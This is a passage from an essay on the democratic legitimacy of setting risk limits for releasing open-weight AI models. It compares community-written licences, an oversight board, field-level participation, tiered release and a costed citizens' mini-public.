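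A second argument concerns legitimacy, and it applies even if the company chooses well. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does, as with a slave who has a kind master. On this view, a sensible limit on a model's hacking ability gives hospital patients little security if the executives who set it can loosen it whenever they choose. A company may answer that it isn't a state and that anyone who dislikes its rules can use a competitor's model. A hospital that downloads Llama can do that, but its patients can't choose which model an attacker uses.

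John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that even well-meaning rulers overlook the interests of people who have no part in ruling. In a recent example, Choksi, Huda and colleagues helped three disability organisations write licences for photographs of their members (*Terms of Care*, 2026). The organisation for people with dwarfism banned all pharmaceutical use, including medical research, because its members are proud of who they are and had long refused to help market treatments that would change them. A company's lawyers would probably have listed medical research as a good use.

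Developers seldom look for this kind of knowledge when they set limits on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety documents, found no evidence that Google DeepMind had asked the public how much risk it would accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies mostly rely on thresholds for particular abilities, often without a margin for error, and that methods for judging whether a model's overall risk is acceptable are still underdeveloped.

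In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in the autumn of 2024. Respondents generally agreed that several kinds of organisation should set thresholds, and that neither companies nor governments should do so alone. About 70% of the people invited came from a network that advises the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on AI policy, and they may favour shared decisions more than engineers do.

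### The case for leaving it to developers

Defenders of open weights often say that publishing them already gives people control. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that organisations that use a model know best what their work requires, and that open weights let them adapt the model to suit. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen. The article warns that the alternative is "digital feudalism", in which everyone rents essential technology from a few large companies.

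The power to modify a model gives a hospital more control over the model's answers than any public consultation has. But only people with the weights and the skill to change them have this power, and using it does nothing to protect people who never use the model. However carefully a hospital retrains its own copy, a criminal's copy will be unaffected.

The AI Frontiers article allows for compulsory outside evaluation before release, along with a written account of why the developer decided to go ahead. The remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. The article argues that governments should restrict a model only when the evidence makes them confident that its risk is unacceptable. That rule is reasonable for most products, which a government can withdraw once the evidence arrives, but the most convincing evidence against an open-weight model may be harm done by copies that nobody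 can withdraw.

In his August 2026 letter, published by Meta, Zuckerberg makes a different argument, that wide distribution keeps power in check. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he argues that one person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if such tools were widespread, people would use them to find and repair weaknesses.

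The hacking example works only if defenders can use the tool as quickly as attackers. A hospital with two technicians and a ten-year-old scanner has to fix every weakness, because an attacker needs only one. Zuckerberg seems to see this difficulty, since he proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems early. He is more cautious about biology, where he admits there are few precedents, and suggests controlling dangerous materials.

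Distribution would also be less equal than the letter implies. Austin points out that 22% of Americans have no broadband at home and 33% of the world's people have no internet access. Even if everyone had the same tools, someone would still have chosen which tools to distribute. Meta argued for giving superintelligence to everyone, then withheld the weights of its best model two months later. Wide distribution may limit what users can do to one another, but it doesn't limit the company's choice of which models to release.

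Developers have a better argument in their expertise, since few people can judge whether a test of hacking skill is sound. But David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing more than other people doesn't by itself entitle anyone to rule them. That leaves open how a public that knows less could decide well. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that citizens' assemblies judge how much risk society should bear, while specialists diagnose technical failures. For emergencies, an assembly could agree in advance on what officials may do, and afterwards review whether they kept to it.

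This division also partly addresses the complaint about speed, because a group can decide how much risk is acceptable while the model is still in training. The public doesn't necessarily want to slow things down, either. According to EPFL's report on a 2025 citizens' assembly on AI, participants thought the technology might be moving too fast for politics and called on the authorities to act without delay.

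Competition is the hardest objection to answer. Zuckerberg warns in his letter that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models get ahead. A developer that lets outsiders set a strict limit may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the public may be no safer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes a 2025 case in which Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4 closed and warned that it might help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, beat it on combined scores for general ability. Those scores don't measure help with weapons, but they show how little one company's caution may achieve.

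Ovadya and colleagues reply that a well-funded process need not be slow and may do a company less harm than losing public trust or being broken up. That argument might persuade a company to consult people about its chatbot's manners, but it is less convincing for a limit that could keep its flagship model off the market while a competitor sells something similar. Limits that outsiders set on dangerous abilities will probably work only if they apply to several developers at once, through a law such as the EU's AI Act or an agreement between companies. One developer could still try the method first, as long as it adds little delay.

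### Which public counts

*Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Goodin, examines the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The principle is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what the group decides, and what it decides depends on who is in it. Goodin concludes that the only safe answer is to include everyone who might possibly be affected, which for most large decisions means nearly everyone on Earth. Although this sounds absurd for a town's parking rules, it is close to literally true for the release of a model's weights, because someone in any country can download the model and use it against someone in any other.

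Elected governments can't fully solve this. If Congress regulated Meta, American voters would gain a say in Llama, but the student in Nairobi still wouldn't have one. She has even less influence over China's rules for DeepSeek. The world's users also don't form the defined community that Garrido-Merchán's test requires for a commons.

Choosing participants by lot would partly solve the problem that eight billion people can't discuss a model together, since everyone could have some chance of being asked. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists several ways to organise this. In one, partners in many countries hold local discussions following a common plan and combine the results. In another, an expert group pays existing assemblies to take up questions about AI. For example, a standing assembly on climate change might consider the environmental effects of data centres.

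Someone then has to combine what people said in dozens of languages. If a language model does this, its summary could replace their opinions with those of a small part of the world. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. Some of the models' values were more secular or more individualist than those of any society surveyed.

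Who should decide also depends on the question. Choosing people by worldwide lottery makes sense for deciding a limit on catastrophic risk, because almost anyone could be a victim, but not for deciding a narrower question such as how a triage assistant should handle an overdose.

### Five designs compared

Researchers and campaigners have proposed several ways to let outsiders take part in these decisions. Each design applies to a different decision, so a developer could use more than one.

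| Design | Who takes part | Decision it reaches | Does it bind the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community-written licence | The group that supplied the data | How others may use that data | Yes on paper, if a court upholds it |
| Oversight body | Appointed members from outside the company | Whether a release meets set criteria | Only if the company agrees in advance or a law requires it |
| Mini-public on thresholds | People chosen by lot | How much risk is acceptable | Only if the company agrees in advance or a law requires it |
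| Layered participation | People in one field, such as nurses and patients | How that field adapts, tests and uses a model | No, though it can bind organisations in the field |
| Tiered release | Safety institutes and specialists | Who may have the weights, and on what conditions | Only through a law or an agreement |

### Licences written by the people in the photographs

The three organisations in *Terms of Care* represent people with dwarfism or impaired vision. Each had collected 400 photographs that it thought portrayed its members well, to train and test image generators. Choksi and colleagues interviewed the head of each project and taught all three the basics of licensing in a 90-minute online class. Each then spent an hour building a licence from a worksheet. They could start from a standard licence that gives up all rights or from one that requires users to credit the source and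 share their changes on the same terms. All three chose the stricter licence and added their own rules.

The organisations based their added rules on experience. A Kenyan organisation for people with impaired vision banned any alteration of the photographs because it had seen pictures of disabled people turned into memes, and many of its members are children. Another organisation ruled out facial recognition and military or police use. The organisation for people with dwarfism also excluded the entertainment industry, naming wrestling and circus performance.

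These licences have a firmer legal basis than Meta's, because a person took each photograph and copyright clearly protects it. An American developer might still argue that it needs no permission to train on published pictures. The drafting also has a problem similar to the one with Alibaba's usage policy. The standard licence that all three started from lets anyone adapt the work, so a ban on alteration contradicts it unless a lawyer rewrites its text.

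The Kenyan project leader asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would respect them. Outsiders who want to enforce a data licence face the same obstacles as Meta with its model licences, and a charity has much less money for lawyers. The study also relied on one person to represent each organisation, and it didn't track what happened once the licences were in use. A developer could adapt the worksheet to let patients or nurses draft part of a model's acceptable-use policy, though nobody is known to have tried this with a large model's weights.

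### An oversight board for releases

Meta's Oversight Board is the best evidence that a technology company can bind itself to outsiders' rulings. Meta paid for the board through a separate trust so that it couldn't punish an unwelcome decision by cutting the board's budget. The company has generally carried out the board's rulings on individual posts. A similar body for AI models could check each model against published criteria before release and refuse permission to upload the weights. Its members could include a patients' advocate and a hospital security chief as well as AI specialists.

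The board usually hears a case after Meta has removed a post or left it up, and Meta can reverse either choice. A board for open weights would have to rule before release, without a complaint from anyone harmed, and would need access to test results that the company would rather keep private. The present board allows up to 90 days for an ordinary case, and Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the closed model it matched by only 93 days, so a release board would need to start work during testing.

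The company could also limit such a board by deciding what to send it. The Oversight Board's advice on general policy doesn't bind Meta. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hate speech and ended its American fact-checking programme without first asking the board for an opinion, and the board later criticised the changes as hasty. A release board would need the right to examine every model above a set level of ability. Otherwise the company could classify a release it didn't want examined as routine.

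### Participation one field at a time

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the age of foundation models*, doubt that people can have much direct influence on a general-purpose model. They argue that there is a "participatory ceiling" because companies have little reason to share power and because participants can discuss a model meant for every purpose only in the abstract. A teacher, for example, can say much more about a tutoring program in her own classroom than about whether being respectful matters more than being clear.

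One proposal would add two layers above the general model, or "foundation". The middle layer, or "subfloor", would serve a whole field such as health care or journalism. A non-profit, union or local government would run it and maintain shared data, tests, adapted models and ways to complain. The top layer, or "surface", would be a single product in a single place, where the people affected would help decide whether to use AI at all.

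For the triage assistant, nurses' associations and patients' groups in several countries could pool anonymous cases and retrain one open-weight model to answer questions about lethal doses. They would then test whether the retraining had weakened anything else. Each hospital could use the retrained model and let its own staff and patients decide whether software should rank people in the waiting room. The patient described earlier, who had swallowed painkillers, might have some influence through a group that represents people like him.

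Open weights suit this design well because the groups can adapt the model without the developer's permission. But the evidence for the design is thin. Suresh and colleagues present three hypothetical cases, in medicine, journalism and banking, each informed by a conversation with a specialist. They also warn that adding layers makes it harder to say who is responsible for harm, and that the work may fall on people who already have too little time and power. The design also can't govern the decision to release the weights, so it doesn't help someone whose hospital is attacked by a person using the same model.

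### Releasing weights in tiers

Tiered release replaces the choice between open and closed with several levels of access. Özcan and colleagues would keep downloads open for most models. For a model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download the weights. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the files. Government safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as biosecurity.

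Medical research already works this way. UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million volunteers, gives access to approved researchers who agree to protect it. But when Meta released the first LLaMA model under restricted access, its weights leaked within about a week. A sandbox avoids the risk of such a leak, but it gives researchers less freedom and someone has to pay to run it.

The proposed design gives affected people no defined part in drawing the lines between tiers, and it cannot compel a developer that ignores it. Özcan and colleagues also found no common standard for deciding when an advanced model is safe to publish. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. Specialists can advise on whether to withhold such a model, but the decision involves the kind of trade-off that a mini-public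 could consider.

### A mini-public sets the limit for one release

Public bodies and other organisations have held more than 1,000 deliberative assemblies, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, and banks and pension funds have used them too. None is known to have set a threshold for releasing a model's weights. The closest precedent is an exercise in which the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which also worked on Anthropic's experiment, asked members of the public to rank the risks of AI. CIP (2023) reported that participants cared more about good governance than about any particular risk, and recommended, among other things, that companies show they enforce their acceptable-use policies.

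Suppose a developer is training a model about as capable as Muse Spark Open and intends to publish the weights. Before seeing the test results, the developer signs a contract with an independent foundation promising not to upload the model if the model's hacking risk exceeds a limit that the public will set. The foundation chooses five countries by lot, giving more populous countries a better chance, and recruits 40 people in each. It asks them what yearly chance they would accept of the release contributing to a cyberattack that kills more than 50 people.

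The panels meet online for six days over three weekends. They hear from hospitals that have been attacked, small companies that depend on open models, security researchers and the developer. They also have to decide whether to count all the danger the model poses or only what it adds to the danger from models already public. OpenAI's critics attacked its reasoning about gpt-oss on this point.

The timetable and costs below are assumptions, chosen to show the scale.

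| Weeks | Step | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Recruit 200 people; prepare briefings that supporters and critics of release both check | $260,000 |
| 7–11 | Hold the meetings, with pay of $150 a day, facilitators and interpreters | $530,000 |
| 12–13 | Specialists turn the limit into test scores, and ten members of each panel question them about it | $100,000 |
| 14–16 | Outside testers check the developer's results, and the foundation publishes the outcome | $110,000 |
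| 1–16 | Ten staff | $400,000 |
| | Reserve of 15% | $210,000 |
| | Total | $1,610,000 |

If developing the model costs $300 million, the mini-public adds about half of one percent. An in-person process would be more expensive: the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which brought 150 people together for seven weekends in 2019 and 2020, cost more than €5 million. Even several times the assumed cost would be small for a leading developer.

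Time is a bigger constraint. Meta took nine months to go from Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 and six from Muse Spark to Muse Wonder. The panels' sixteen weeks fit within either gap if they begin while the model is in training. If they began only once the model was ready, they would delay its release by 112 days, which is longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag. The panels couldn't meet again for every minor update, so the contract might apply the same limit to later versions for a year.

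Suppose the five panels choose annual risk limits of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 5,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. A company could run a hosted model under different limits in different countries, but downloaded weights cross borders, so one limit has to apply to everyone. If that limit is the median, 1 in 10,000, the strictest panel would face ten times the risk it accepted, which is a drawback of a common rule.

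A risk limit for one model can also mislead, because risk accumulates across models. If developers released 100 such models, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one would contribute that year would be 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100, or about 1%. The panels should see this combined figure before they choose.

The plan is most likely to fail when specialists compare the model with the limit. They might put the risk at 1 in 20,000 but consider anything from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 2,000 plausible. The model would then meet the limit on their best estimate but not on their cautious one. The panels should therefore also decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, or the developer's staff will decide it. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed warned that reliable methods for estimating such risks are lacking and that companies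 may underestimate them, so a precise limit could hide the fact that the risk estimate is a guess.

The contract matters too, because a promise alone may not be kept. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. The convention's members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. Under the contract, the foundation could ask a court to stop an upload that broke the terms, or the developer could deposit money that it would forfeit for a breach. But neither remedy would recover weights that had already been released, and a determined company might think the penalty worth paying.

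### When consultation decorates a decision

Sherry Arnstein, an American official who had worked on urban renewal, argued in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) that participation without redistribution of power lets those in charge claim they considered everyone, while only some people benefit. Suresh and colleagues worry about the same problem, now often called participation-washing, and admit that their own design could enable it on a larger scale. For example, a company can pay for a good discussion, publish the parts that agree with its plans and present those plans as the public's.

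This is a reason to look closely at what happens to the results. Ovadya and colleagues' "democracy levels" help do this by measuring how much power over a particular decision has moved from an authority that could act alone to a democratic process.

| Level | What the process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone | Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as far as is known |
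| 1 | Informs the authority, which interprets the results as it likes | Meta's Community Forums |
| 2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect unless the authority vetoes or changes it under rules set beforehand | A panel drafts a rule for a chatbot, and the company must follow its own published procedure to reject it |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The mini-public above |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a set condition arises | The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts |
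| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | None known among AI developers |

To move the hypothetical mini-public from level 3 to level 4, the company would also have to promise to convene the panels whenever it notifies the European Commission about one of its largest models, as developers are already required to do. It then couldn't skip the panels for a release that it expected to be unpopular.

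A process can reach a high level without being democratic, so Ovadya and colleagues also assess whether participants represent the population, understand the issue and have time to discuss it, and whether the authority can legally bind itself. The Oversight Board reaches level 4 on posts, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public. The Community Forums are meant to be representative but stay at level 1. Neither is both representative and powerful, though a company might be tempted to praise the forums for their representativeness and the board for its power.

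Two of the 14 people who wrote the framework worked at Meta's research laboratory, though its rating of Meta's forums is no higher than an outside critic might give. A more serious weakness is that the framework does not specify which decisions a company should share. A developer could reach level 4 on its chatbot's default personality and stay at level 0 on the release of weights. Anyone who uses the levels to test a company's claims should therefore start with the decision that could do the most harm to people who never chose to use the model.
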